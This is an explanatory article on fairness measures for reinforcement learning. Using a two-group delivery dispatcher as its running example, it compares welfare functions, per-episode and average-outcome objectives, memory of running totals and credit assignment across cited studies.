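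That range is useful, but α has no obvious everyday meaning. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) repeats a common criticism that people often can't tell in advance which value suits their application. For the dispatcher, a designer can list the outcomes and judge which looks right. In a larger problem, comparing outcomes this way requires training a policy for each candidate value.

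### Generalised Gini welfare

*Generalised Gini welfare* sorts the outcomes from lowest to highest and multiplies them by weights that fall along the list:

w_1 × (lowest) + w_2 × (second lowest) + … + w_n × (highest).

A unit for the worst-off group earns w_1 and a unit for the best-off group earns w_n, so moving a unit from the best-off group to the worst-off earns w_1 − w_n. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) uses this measure and shows that familiar criteria are special cases of it. Putting all the weight on the lowest outcome gives the worst-off criterion. Making each weight vastly larger than the next gives *leximin*, which raises the lowest outcome first, then the second lowest, and so on.

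The shaped objectives for the dispatcher also have this form. The total plus the worst-off bonus equals (1 + λ) low + high, and the total minus the gap penalty equals (1 + λ) low + (1 − λ) high. While B is behind, its weight is 1 + λ in both. They differ only in A's weight, which the worst-off bonus leaves at 1 and the gap penalty reduces to 1 − λ. Once λ exceeds 1, the gap penalty makes A's weight negative, so the objective is no longer a generalised Gini welfare.

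### What a welfare measure should satisfy

Welfare economists have proposed several properties that such a measure should have. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) require three of them in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. *Efficiency* means that giving one group more without giving any other less should improve the score. *Impartiality* means that the score shouldn't depend on which group has which outcome, so (27, 2) and (2, 27) should score the same. *Equity*, which economists call the *Pigou–Dalton condition*, means that a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one should improve the score, provided it doesn't simply reverse the gap.

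The next table shows how much each score improves or worsens from a starting point of (27, 2). For the Gini coefficient, a plus sign means inequality falls.

| Measure | One more unit for B | One more unit for A | One unit moved from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Gap penalty | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Worst-off bonus | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Jain index | +0.036 | −0.003 | +0.040 |
| Gini coefficient | +0.031 | −0.002 | +0.034 |
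| Nash welfare, with 1 added | +0.29 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| α-fair welfare, α = 0.5 | +0.64 | +0.19 | +0.44 |
| Generalised Gini welfare, ¾ and ¼ | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 |

The gap penalty, the Jain index and the Gini coefficient fail on efficiency (marked with minus signs) because each gets worse when A gains and B loses nothing. The worst-off bonus passes only weakly, since it never falls when someone gains but often doesn't rise.

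The transfer doesn't change the plain total. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) states the Pigou–Dalton condition as requiring that such a transfer increase welfare, or at least not decrease it, and the total meets only the weaker version. Siddique and colleagues require more than this and conclude that a plain sum generally fails on equity.

Every measure in the table is impartial. A designer would break this impartiality by giving a named group extra weight, for example to favour premium customers. Making up for past neglect may well be a good reason to do so.

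The Pigou–Dalton condition covers only transfers in which nothing is lost. The dispatcher can't make such a transfer, because A loses 3 units for every 2 that B gains. Two measures can both satisfy the condition even though one rewards this exchange and the other penalises it. For example, the exchange lowers α-fair welfare at α = 0 but raises it at α = 3.

Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, ask for two more technical properties. One is concavity: a blend of two allocations should score at least as high as the same blend of their scores. The other is normalisation, so that if every group receives 10, for example, the score is 10 and the designer can weigh it against money or output. By their account, the Gini coefficient fails on efficiency, concavity and normalisation. They fix this by multiplying the average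 outcome by one minus the Gini coefficient. With two groups, this gives ¾ low + ¼ high, the generalised Gini welfare in the tables.

Tu and colleagues also describe a family of repaired measures, each equal to the average outcome minus a multiple of an inequality penalty. They state that every member satisfies their conditions if the penalty is convex, treats the groups alike and is zero when outcomes are equal. But a large enough multiple violates the efficiency condition. For example, the average minus the gap is 14.5 − 25 = −10.5 at (27, 2) and falls to 15 − 26 = −11 if A gains a unit. A designer who adopts such a measure should check the size of the multiple as well as the form of the penalty.

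Their conditions also exclude measures that count how many groups reach a threshold. Suppose the dispatcher earns a bonus for each group that receives at least 13 units. A needs five slots to reach 13 and B needs seven, so ten slots aren't enough for both. The bonus is then the same at (30, 0) as at (15, 10), and moving from (15, 10) to (12, 12) loses it. With any positive weight on the bonus, the best policy gives B nothing.

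### What the measure compares

All these formulas take one number per group, and what that number measures can matter as much as which formula is used. Jain and colleagues treated these as separate choices and deliberately left open what to measure. For a computer network, they listed response time, throughput, throughput multiplied by distance, and the fraction of each user's demand that the network meets.

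Per-member averages account for differences in group size, but raising a small group's average takes fewer units. If B had a tenth as many members as A, one unit given to B would raise B's average ten times as much as one unit given to A would raise A's.

Measuring fairness by the share of need met can change which group counts as worst off. Suppose A could use 30 units and B only 12. The equal policy then meets all of B's need and 40 per cent of A's. A dispatcher that maximised the lower rate would choose (18, 8), which meets 60 per cent of A's need and 67 per cent of B's.

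Such rates also give people a reason to exaggerate. If B falsely claimed to need 24 units, the same rule would choose (15, 10), and B would gain 2 units. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) warn that a high-scoring learned rule can't be used as intended if people get service by misreporting their needs or how much they value it. Their solution relies on charging for the service, which a hospital or public agency may not want to do.

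Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, divide each group's gain over a baseline by the largest gain possible for that group, then maximise the lowest of these fractions. This matches a solution to bargaining problems that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. The 2026 paper is about prediction, where several groups have to share one model, but the idea applies directly to scarce slots.

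In the paper's main example, a model predicts the income of workers in North Dakota from age alone. Non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain from a good model as white workers. A standard method, *minimax regret*, minimises the largest shortfall from any group's own best result. It achieved 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74 per cent for white workers, whose predictions were worse than guessing the average income. Maximising relative improvement gave both groups 57 per cent of their possible improvement.

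For the dispatcher, the baseline is no service. A could receive at most 30 units and B at most 20. Three reasonable aims lead to three different policies.

| Aim | Best outcomes (A, B) | What it equalises |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the lowest outcome | 12, 12 | Each group receives 12 units |
| Reduce the largest shortfall from a group's own best | 18, 8 | Each group falls 12 units short |
| Raise the lowest fraction of a group's own best | 15, 10 | Each group receives half its best |

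Rescaling one group's benefit doesn't change the answer under relative improvement, which helps when the groups' benefits aren't in comparable units. Relative improvement also avoids a weakness that *Operational Research* describes in Nash bargaining, where some parties can end up worse off when new options become available. Its drawback is that the less a group could gain, the less it is due. If B has low potential because nobody ever built a depot near it, relative improvement does not correct for that.

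Overlapping groups add a further difficulty. Suppose a service records district and age, and its benefits fall as follows.

| | Younger | Older | District total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the depot | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Far from the depot | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Age total | 10 | 10 | |

Both districts receive 10 units and so do both age groups, so every measure that compares districts or age groups shows perfect equality. Yet older people near the depot and younger people far from it get nothing. A designer can add the four combinations of district and age as groups, but these groups are smaller, so the estimates are noisier. Even then, as Cimpean and colleagues point out, group measures can't detect unfair treatment of individuals within a group, and satisfying a measure of individual fairness doesn't guarantee fairness between groups.

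### Priority to the worst-off, or equality as such

The choice of formula reflects a disagreement about whether (30, 0) is wrong because B has nothing or because A has so much more than B.

The first answer leads to priority for the worst-off. Its best-known form is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which inspired the worst-off criterion. Chen and Hooker (2021) apply similar reasoning to mortgage lending in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*. They argue that people object to biased lending largely because it harms an already disadvantaged group, so a lender should measure the harm itself and not only the difference in approval rates. A loan may also do more good for a poorer applicant, which a comparison of approval rates would miss. A welfare measure over all applicants also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which groups deserve protection.

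The case for equality rests partly on law and partly on how people judge their treatment. Cimpean and colleagues note that the law requires fairness between men and women in hiring, whatever the effect on anyone's total welfare. Jain and colleagues assume that users compare their share with what others get and become dissatisfied when someone already favoured receives more. The gap itself can also harm the worse-off group, as when B's members wait longer because A's members always get the early hospital appointments.

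A policy can treat a group poorly even when rates are equal across groups. Cimpean and colleagues warn that an employer could satisfy statistical parity by hiring underqualified women, then later cite their performance as a reason to hire more men.

The two views differ on the choice between (20, 10) and (12, 10). Priority to the worst-off gives no reason to prefer the second, since B gets the same and A loses 8 units. Someone who values equality for its own sake would think the second is better in at least one respect. If someone prefers (12, 10) because A's advantage hurts B, the designer could subtract that harm from B's outcome, and then both views might favour (12, 10).

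Giving the worst-off strict priority can greatly reduce total output. If a slot for B yielded only half a unit, maximising the lowest outcome would give B eight of the ten slots, for outcomes of (6, 4), and lose two thirds of the possible output. Nash welfare would split the slots evenly, for outcomes of (15, 2.5), which is 9 units more for A and 1.5 fewer for B. Someone who finds that exchange acceptable wants strong but not absolute priority for the worst-off, and should choose Nash welfare or moderate generalised Gini weights rather than the worst-off criterion alone.

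## Fairness within each episode and fairness on average

A fairness measure turns one set of group outcomes into one score, but a policy can produce different outcomes in different episodes because the environment or the policy's own choices may be random. A designer therefore has to decide whether to apply the measure at every step, at the end of every episode, or once to the average outcomes of many episodes. This choice can change which policy is best under the measures in the previous section. It makes no difference for the plain total, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

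### Three objectives that look alike

*Scalarisation* means turning several numbers into one, and researchers name the objectives by when it happens. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) defines all three objectives side by side.

| Objective | Technical name | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Per-episode | Expected scalarised returns (ESR) | Score the group outcomes of each episode, then average the scores |
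| Average-outcome | Scalarised expected returns (SER) | Average each group's outcome over all episodes, then score the averages |
| Per-step | Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) | Score the groups' rewards at each step, add up the scores, then average over episodes |

Suppose the dispatcher draws lots each morning. With probability 0.4, group A gets all ten slots and the outcomes are (30, 0). With probability 0.6, group B gets them all, giving (0, 20). Under this *coin-flip policy*, A averages 0.4 × 30 = 12 units and B averages 0.6 × 20 = 12, the same as under the equal policy, but on any given day one group gets nothing.

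| Policy | Average outcomes (A, B) | Average total | Worst-off bonus, per-episode | Worst-off bonus, average-outcome | Worst-off bonus, per-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 30, 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | 12, 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 12, 12 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The average-outcome objective gives the coin-flip and equal policies the same score at every weight λ. Under the per-episode objective, the coin-flip policy receives no bonus, so it scores 6 units below the efficient policy however large λ is.

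A bonus given at the end of each episode produces the per-episode objective, because training applies the fairness measure to a single day's outcomes and then averages the resulting returns. To optimise the average-outcome objective, a designer has to estimate each group's average over many episodes before applying the measure. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) does this with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's settings directly towards a higher return. The program estimates every group's average outcome, ranks the groups, and gives the largest weight to rewards for the group with the lowest average. On a day when A got everything, B would receive no extra weight unless B was also behind on average.

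### Scoring each slot separately

A worst-off bonus computed at each step is always zero because a slot serves only one group. The lower of 3 and 0 is 0, and so is the lower of 0 and 2. The efficient policy therefore remains optimal at any λ.

A per-step gap penalty doesn't help, and a large one does harm. The gap within a slot equals the benefit that the slot delivers, so the shaped objective becomes (1 − λ) times the total benefit. The best policy still gives everything to A when λ is below 1, and leaves all ten slots empty when λ is above 1.

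No measure that is both impartial and efficient, as defined earlier, can solve this problem. Impartiality requires (0, 2) to score the same as (2, 0), and efficiency requires (3, 0) to score at least as high as (2, 0). So when each slot is scored on its own, giving it to A never scores lower than giving it to B.

The bonus instalments described earlier avoid this problem because they reward changes in the score of the running totals, not the score of each slot. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses such instalments for a wide class of measures.

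Per-step scoring makes sense when a single step can do harm that later steps can't undo. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent crash. Per-step scoring can also suit decisions that affect every group at once, such as a traffic-light change that shortens one queue while lengthening three others.

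### Averaging before or after scoring

The worst-off bonus, the gap penalty, Nash welfare, α-fair welfare and generalised Gini welfare are all concave in the sense defined earlier, and averaging over episodes blends their outcomes. For these measures, the average of the per-episode scores therefore never exceeds the score of the average outcomes (*Jensen's inequality*). Under the coin-flip policy, the two differ by the full 12 units.

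The Jain index and the Gini coefficient give no such guarantee. Suppose the dispatcher alternates between days with outcomes of (30, 0) and half-empty days with (6, 6). The Jain index is 0.5 on the first type of day and 1 on the second, so it averages 0.75. The average outcomes are (18, 3), which have an index of 0.66, so the average-outcome objective is stricter here.

The order of scoring and averaging can also reverse a choice between two options. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) compare two lotteries using the score x₁² + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the two outcomes. The first lottery pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second pays (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. Scoring the average outcomes gives 18 for the first lottery and about 12 for the second. Averaging the scores gives 19 for the first and 19.4 for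 the second, which reverses the ranking. This score rewards extremes, so it is unsuitable for measuring fairness, but the same reversal can happen with a fairness measure. At λ = 1, the efficient policy scores 30 either way, while the coin-flip policy scores 36 if the designer scores the averages and 24 if the designer scores each day.

### When drawing lots is the best policy

Under the average-outcome objective, a policy that chooses at random can beat every policy that doesn't. Kim and colleagues give a small example with two objectives and three actions, scored by Nash welfare, the product of the two outcomes. Two of the actions score 9 and the third scores 16. Choosing between the first two with equal probability gives average outcomes that score 25, so this is the best policy if the designer scores the averages. If the designer scores each episode instead, the random policy scores only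 9, and the third action is best.

The dispatcher's ten slots can be split to give both groups equal outcomes, so randomising gains nothing there. With nine slots and λ = 1, randomising improves the average-outcome score. The best fixed split gives A four slots and B five, for outcomes of (12, 10) and a score of 22 + 10 = 32. If the dispatcher used that split on 60 per cent of days and gave A three slots and B six on the others, both groups would average 10.8 units, and the average-outcome score would be 21.6 + 10.8 = 32.4. The per-episode score of the same mixture is only 31.2, because it is an average of the two splits' scores and can't exceed the higher one.

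Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) state in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, for any concave measure applied to average outcomes, some random policy does at least as well as the best deterministic one. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer also prove that such a policy does not need the running totals, because its action probabilities can depend on the current state alone. Drawing lots before every slot would therefore be enough for the dispatcher. Training that sets a minimum for each group's average outcome can also produce mixtures of this kind.

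The strongest reason to allow drawing lots is that some goods can't be shared. If the day had only one slot, the outcomes would be (3, 0) or (0, 2), and the worst-off group would get nothing either way. An episode-end bonus would always be zero, so the best policy would give the slot to A every day. Under the average-outcome objective with λ = 1, the best policy would give the slot to A with probability 0.4 and to B with probability 0.6. Similarly, a hospital with one free bed can't split it between two patients, but it can give both a chance by drawing lots.

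### How the per-episode objective treats luck

The per-episode objective also penalises variation milder than all-or-nothing days. Suppose the dispatcher draws lots before each of the ten slots, again with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Each group still averages 12 units, and most days are fairly balanced, but the lower of the two daily outcomes now averages about 9.0 units, compared with 12 under the equal policy. At λ = 0.6, the equal policy beats the efficient one, but this policy scores 29.4, below the efficient policy's 30.

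Designers often want to penalise avoidable swings. But much of the variation in real problems is beyond the policy's control, and then the per-episode objective may reduce service to the group that suffers from it. Suppose the road to B is unreliable. Each slot for B yields 4 units on half of all days and nothing on the other half. The average is still 2, and the dispatcher learns which kind of day it was only after the last slot.

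| Slots (A, B) | Outcomes on a good day | Outcomes on a bad day | Average outcomes | Per-episode score, λ = 1 | Average-outcome score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 6, 4 | 18, 16 | 18, 0 | 18, 8 | 34 | 34 |
| 4, 6 | 12, 24 | 12, 0 | 12, 12 | 30 | 36 |

The best policy under the episode-end bonus now gives B four slots instead of six, so B's average falls from 12 units to 8. On a bad day, the dispatcher cannot earn a bonus. On a good day, B needs only four slots to come close to A, and more slots mostly reduce the bonus by making A the worst-off group. A designer who wanted to compensate B for its poor road would instead give it fewer slots, whereas scoring the averages keeps B at six.

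### The dispute over which objective is fair

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the per-episode objective. They don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and balanced only on average. In their example, a random policy gives 1 unit to one of two users, chosen with equal probability, and nothing to the other. A second policy always gives both users slightly less than half a unit. They measure fairness by the geometric mean, a form of Nash welfare. The random policy scores slightly higher when this measure is applied to the users' average outcomes, but it scores zero in every episode when the measure is applied to each one separately.

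They accept that this choice makes the best policy harder to compute. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best per-episode Nash welfare in all problems, even when nothing is random and the algorithm knows every state. Their proof uses a problem much like the dispatcher's, in which items arrive one at a time and each action gives the current item to one user. Choosing the best policy then amounts to dividing indivisible goods to maximise the product of what the users receive, which is known to be hard. Ten identical slots are easy because there are few ways to divide them, but a hundred different deliveries might not be.

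Scoring the averages removes this difficulty. Giving someone an item with probability 0.3 adds 0.3 of its value to their average, so indivisible items behave as if the dispatcher could divide them. Given a correct model of the environment, a program can efficiently compute the randomised policy that maximises the Nash welfare of average outcomes.

That policy is hard to learn by trial and error. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) show why in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, using a simulated trader who flies to another planet and back. The trader should be as fast as possible while completing at least 88 per cent of missions. The best plan is to take a quick outward route that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, then a slow, safe route home. But once the trader has arrived, a quicker route home with a 90 per cent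 chance of success seems good enough, even though taking it would lower the overall success rate to 81 per cent. The right route home depends on the missions that failed on the way out, which belong to other episodes.

Siddique and colleagues, in their 2026 work on inference-time alignment, take the opposite view to Fan and colleagues. They argue that averaging the welfare of episodes cannot ensure fairness, because welfare functions are non-linear, and that a designer must optimise the welfare of the average outcomes to guarantee fair treatment. Non-linearity explains why the two objectives differ, but it doesn't establish which one is fair. The coin-flip policy is a counterexample to the guarantee, since it gets the maximum score for its average outcomes but each day leaves one of the groups with nothing.

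Their method doesn't follow their own position, either. It trains a separate network to estimate how much each action will add to welfare, and uses those estimates to adjust the choices of a finished policy. The network's training rewards are changes in the welfare of the running totals. Siddique and colleagues correctly prove that these rewards add up to the average of the final welfare scores, which is the per-episode objective, but they then treat this as equivalent to the welfare of the average outcomes. For generalised Gini welfare, the two are equal if the groups finish in the same order in every episode, because each group then always gets the same weight, but they are not equal under the coin-flip policy.

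In their tests, Siddique and colleagues average the outcomes of 100 runs and then apply the welfare function, so they train on one objective and measure the other. This mismatch is less harmful than it sounds because, by Jensen's inequality, a policy's average-outcome score is at least as high as its per-episode score. Raising the per-episode score therefore raises a lower bound on the average-outcome score. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer make this point about one of the three algorithms in their 2020 paper. Some of the confusion comes from terminology. Siddique, Li and Cao describe the objective of Fan and colleagues as scalarised expected returns, although the formula in Fan and colleagues' 2023 paper scores each episode first.

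### Whether the same people return

The two sides partly describe different situations. Hayes and colleagues recommend scoring each episode when people benefit from a single run of the policy, and scoring the averages when they benefit from many runs. Ding and colleagues contrast a patient choosing a treatment, who cares only about their own result, with an employee who wants a shorter daily commute and can tolerate an occasional bad day. This suggests that the choice for a fairness bonus depends on whether the people who lose out in one episode will be there to benefit from the next.

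If the dispatcher serves the same households every day, the coin-flip policy becomes less unfair over time. After one day, the worst-off group has received nothing. After ten days, it has received about 9.0 units a day on average, and after a hundred days about 11.0, compared with 12 under the equal policy. A planned rotation of four days for A and six for B would do better, giving each group exactly 120 units every ten days.

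If different people need the service each day, later days don't help those who missed out, even if the groups stay the same. A hospital will have patients from both groups every week, but a patient turned away one week can't use a bed that someone else receives the next. A coin-flip policy at least gives such patients a chance before the draw, and that may be the fairest option if the hospital can't divide the treatment. When it can treat some patients from each group, drawing lots between whole groups is much harder to defend.

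This test doesn't always favour the objective a paper adopts. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer define their problem as distributing rewards among a fixed set of users, which fits two of their three test cases: roads that meet at a junction and computers that share a network. Their third case simulates sea otters and the abalones they eat, in ten-year episodes. A policy could look balanced on average if it let the otters flourish in half of the episodes and the abalones in the other half. But a conservation agency manages only one decade at a time, and a species that disappears in it doesn't return for the next, so this case calls for scoring each episode.

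The designer also needs to know whether a good day compensates for a bad one, because people who return may still need something every day. Hayes and colleagues describe a power plant that has to limit its pollution. Under a yearly cap, a clean day can make up for a dirty one, so the average matters. If the city instead fines the plant for every day above a limit, a clean day doesn't cancel the fine for a dirty one. Likewise, a household can wait a day for a parcel, but one that relies on delivered meals can't make up for missing Monday's by eating twice as much on Tuesday.

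The designer should choose an episode length that reflects the answer. If the dispatcher's episode lasted ten days instead of one, an episode-end bonus would reward the planned rotation as highly as ten equal days. Lengthening the episode generally brings the per-episode objective closer to the average-outcome objective. If the episode were a single slot, the per-episode objective would be the same as the per-step objective. A designer who inherits a one-day episode from the scheduling software has therefore already set the period over which fairness is measured, perhaps without noticing.

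### Caring about both

Sometimes fairness matters both within each episode and over the long run. Kim and colleagues propose an objective that applies one function to each episode's outcomes, averages the results, and applies a second function to those averages. For the dispatcher, the designer could take the square root of each group's daily outcome, average the square roots over many days, and reward the lower of the two averages. The square root makes the first few units each day count more than later ones.

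Under this objective the equal policy scores 3.46, while the coin-flip policy, with its all-or-nothing days, scores 2.19. If the day had only one slot, the best policy under this objective would still draw lots, giving A the slot about 45 per cent of the time. The combined objective therefore rewards sharing within the day when that is possible, and a fair chance otherwise. However, the designer must choose two functions instead of one.

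Mertens and colleagues tried to combine all three timescales in a simulated workplace, where three employees share three tasks that expose them to a toxin. Each episode is a month of daily assignments. Training on the monthly doses produced a rotation that kept everyone near the safe limit. Training on the long-run averages protected the two more experienced employees and left the third with the dangerous work. Training on the product of the daily, monthly and long-run scores did the same, which they take as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection.

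The experiment is weak evidence about the objectives themselves, because each was trained with a different learning algorithm and in only three runs. The score was also S-shaped, so once an employee's dose was far above the limit, a slightly higher dose barely lowered the score. A score like that can favour sacrificing one person to protect two others, which a concave fairness measure would discourage.

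## How a policy learns from a bonus that arrives only at the end

A fairness bonus that arrives only at the end of an episode makes it harder for training to find a good policy than an ordinary reward does. The policy needs information about what each group has already received, and the training algorithm has to infer from a single number which of the episode's many decisions improved the bonus.

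### Running totals as memory

Suppose nine of the dispatcher's ten slots have been used and λ = 1. If the running totals are (12, 10), the last slot should go to B, for a score of 36 instead of 35. If they are (9, 12), it should go to A, for a score of 36 instead of 32. A policy whose only input is the number of slots left has to make the same choice in both cases.

This does no harm if nothing is random, because the dispatcher can follow a timetable, such as four slots for A and then six for B. But if a van broke down and wasted one of A's slots, a policy without the totals would carry on as if A had received it. Standard reinforcement learning assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In their work on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues prove that when a welfare measure sorts the groups, the best policy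 generally depends on past rewards as well as the current state. Adding the running totals to the state restores the Markov property. A policy doesn't need these totals under the average-outcome objective.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes such problems in general terms. A *status function* turns the history so far into one number for each person or group, such as a running total. A *filter* determines when fairness is assessed, and an *aggregation function* combines the statuses at those moments into one score. For the dispatcher's worst-off bonus, the filter selects only the end of the day, and the aggregation function returns the lower total.

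Alamdari and colleagues then add a memory to the state, with a finite set of possible values, a starting value and a rule for updating it after each action. Their theorem gives the exact condition under which a memory of this kind can replace the full history when computing the status. The status function must have finitely many possible values, and for each value, a machine with a fixed number of internal settings must be able to process any history step by step and determine whether it leads to that value. The dispatcher's totals meet this condition because a ten-slot day allows only 66 combinations. In a service that never ended, the totals could grow without limit, and no finite memory could hold them. They point out that in practice a policy may not run long enough for this to matter.

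With the worst-off bonus or the gap penalty, the dispatcher needs to remember only the number of slots left and the difference between the two running totals, because adding 5 units to both totals raises every possible final score by the same amount. With Nash welfare or the Jain index, it needs both totals, because a given difference matters less when the totals are high.

### Reusing experience

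Adding memory multiplies the number of situations the program has to learn about. Driving to B's district takes the same time whether the totals are (6, 4) or (9, 4), but a program that treats these as separate states may have to learn about each from scratch.

Alamdari and colleagues reduce this waste with an algorithm called FairQCM, short for fair Q-learning with counterfactual memories. After each real step, it makes copies of the experience with different memory values. If serving B changed the totals from (6, 4) to (6, 6), the program also learns what would have happened at (9, 4), where the same trip would have led to (9, 6). This takes no extra trip because the designer has supplied the rules for updating and scoring the totals. They prove that the version with a table of Q-values converges to the optimal values if the program keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its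 learning rate suitably. The algorithm must also choose the alternative memories before it sees the outcome. Otherwise it could copy only lucky outcomes and make them seem more common than they are.

They tested a neural-network version in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps and offers it to one of five customers. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut offered to someone who is absent is wasted. The reward for a wasted doughnut is zero. Otherwise, the reward is the Nash welfare of the number of doughnuts each customer has received so far, with 1 added to each count. FairQCM achieved a higher accumulated score than programs that stored the same totals but made no copies. It also beat a network that had no explicit memory and had to learn what to store, although that network did better than some of the programs that stored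 totals.

The second simulation has a bank choosing among four loan applicants over 40 steps. Two are from a group whose credit scores start at 0.5, and two are from a group whose scores start at 0.9. Repaying a loan raises an applicant's score by 0.1, and defaulting lowers it by 0.1. The reward is minus the difference in the number of loans between the groups, with a large penalty if the bank misses a 10 per cent profit margin. FairQCM again had the best fairness score, and every method reached the margin.

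These results suggest that copying experience helps, but they don't isolate its effect. In the doughnut shop, FairQCM learned from batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the programs that stored totals without copying, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Both simulations also gave the fairness reward at every step, so they show how memory helps but not how well a program learns from a single late bonus.

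### Forgetting the distant past

For long episodes, *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposes giving older benefits less weight. At each step, the program multiplies every group's total by a factor γ_p below 1 and adds the latest benefit. If a group can receive at most 3 units per step and γ_p is 0.9, its total can never exceed 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Without discounting, the totals can keep growing as the episode gets longer. With ten groups and undiscounted totals rounded to a fixed precision, doubling the length of the episode multiplies the possible combinations of totals by about 1,000.

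Kumar and Yeoh's experiment has ten recipients and two indivisible items per step. Two recipients nearly always benefit more than the rest, so a policy that maximises output favours them. The program trained for a million steps in each setting, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and received the fairness reward in increments. When it remembered full totals, it learned to share well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a program without memory. Programs whose remembered totals faded over time kept inequality low at every episode length. Kumar and Yeoh measured inequality with the true totals, so the low inequality isn't a result of scoring with faded ones.

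A factor of 0.9 was enough under Nash welfare, and it halves the weight of a past benefit in about seven steps. The worst-off criterion gives feedback less often and needed a factor of 0.99, which halves the weight in about 69 steps.

The evidence shows only that full totals made learning slow, which doesn't establish Kumar and Yeoh's conclusion that fading is a practical necessity. A million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, so training included few examples of the high totals that occur late in a long episode. Some poorly performing runs also seemed to be still improving when training stopped.

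Fading also changes the objective if the designer computes the bonus from the faded totals. Suppose the dispatcher serves A four times and then B six times. The true totals are (12, 12), but with γ_p = 0.9 the faded totals are about (5.5, 9.4), so A appears well behind. Using faded totals is a mistake in a ten-slot day but easier to defend in a service that runs for years. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice is the only participant for ten steps and then Bob joins. With full totals, Bob might receive everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. They accept that full totals suit areas such as health care and education funding, where the purpose may be to correct old disparities.

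### Dividing one bonus among many decisions

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which decisions led to a reward. At the start of training, the dispatcher might choose A or B at random for each slot. Giving the first slot to B instead of A then raises the average worst-off bonus by about 0.7 units. But the other nine choices also affect the bonus, which has a standard deviation of about 2.4 units from day to day. It would take roughly 170 days of experience for the effect of the first slot to reach twice its standard error.

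The problem grows with the length of the episode. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of Go, where the only reward is a win or a loss after possibly hundreds of moves. Several methods learn to spread such a reward over the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a network to predict the return from the whole sequence of states and actions, then credits each step with its contribution to the prediction. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) surveys other methods, which fit a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return, or divide the return equally. An equal division of a 12-unit bonus would credit each of the dispatcher's slots with 1.2 units, whichever group it served.

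A designer who knows the fairness formula can calculate how to divide the final bonus among the slots instead of having to learn it. As shown earlier, the changes in the score of the running totals add up to the final bonus. If the dispatcher serves A four times and then B six times, the lower total rises by 0 in each of the first four slots and by 2 in each of the last six, and these increments are then weighted by λ.

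Increments show when the lower total rose, but earlier decisions may have helped make the rise possible. If A had received only two slots, the lower total would have stopped at 6. The program still has to learn that A's early slots help raise the lower total later, but it now gets feedback at six points in the day instead of one.

### When the feedback fades during the day

Increments that add up to the final bonus can still be hard to learn from. In their same-day delivery study, Chen and colleagues first rewarded their program with the change in service rates after each order. The denominator of a rate is the number of orders received, which grows all day. Accepting one more order raises a region's rate by 0.067 when three of its first five orders have been accepted, but by only 0.003 when 70 of its first 100 have.

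Early feedback was therefore volatile, and late feedback was almost zero. A neural network estimates values with some error, and by the afternoon that error could easily be larger than the difference in value between accepting and refusing an order. A changing denominator can also let a policy raise its score without helping anyone, as a later section explains.

Chen and colleagues replaced the growing denominators with fixed ones, the expected number of daily orders in each region. Their program receives a basic reward for every accepted order, plus an extra reward if the order comes from the region with the lowest ratio of accepted to expected orders. They compared the two rewards in four simulated settings with two regions, about 500 orders a day and either three or five vehicles. The program that learned from changing rates had an overall service rate 6 to 20 percentage points lower than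 the program that used fixed denominators, and a lowest regional rate 3 to 20 points lower.

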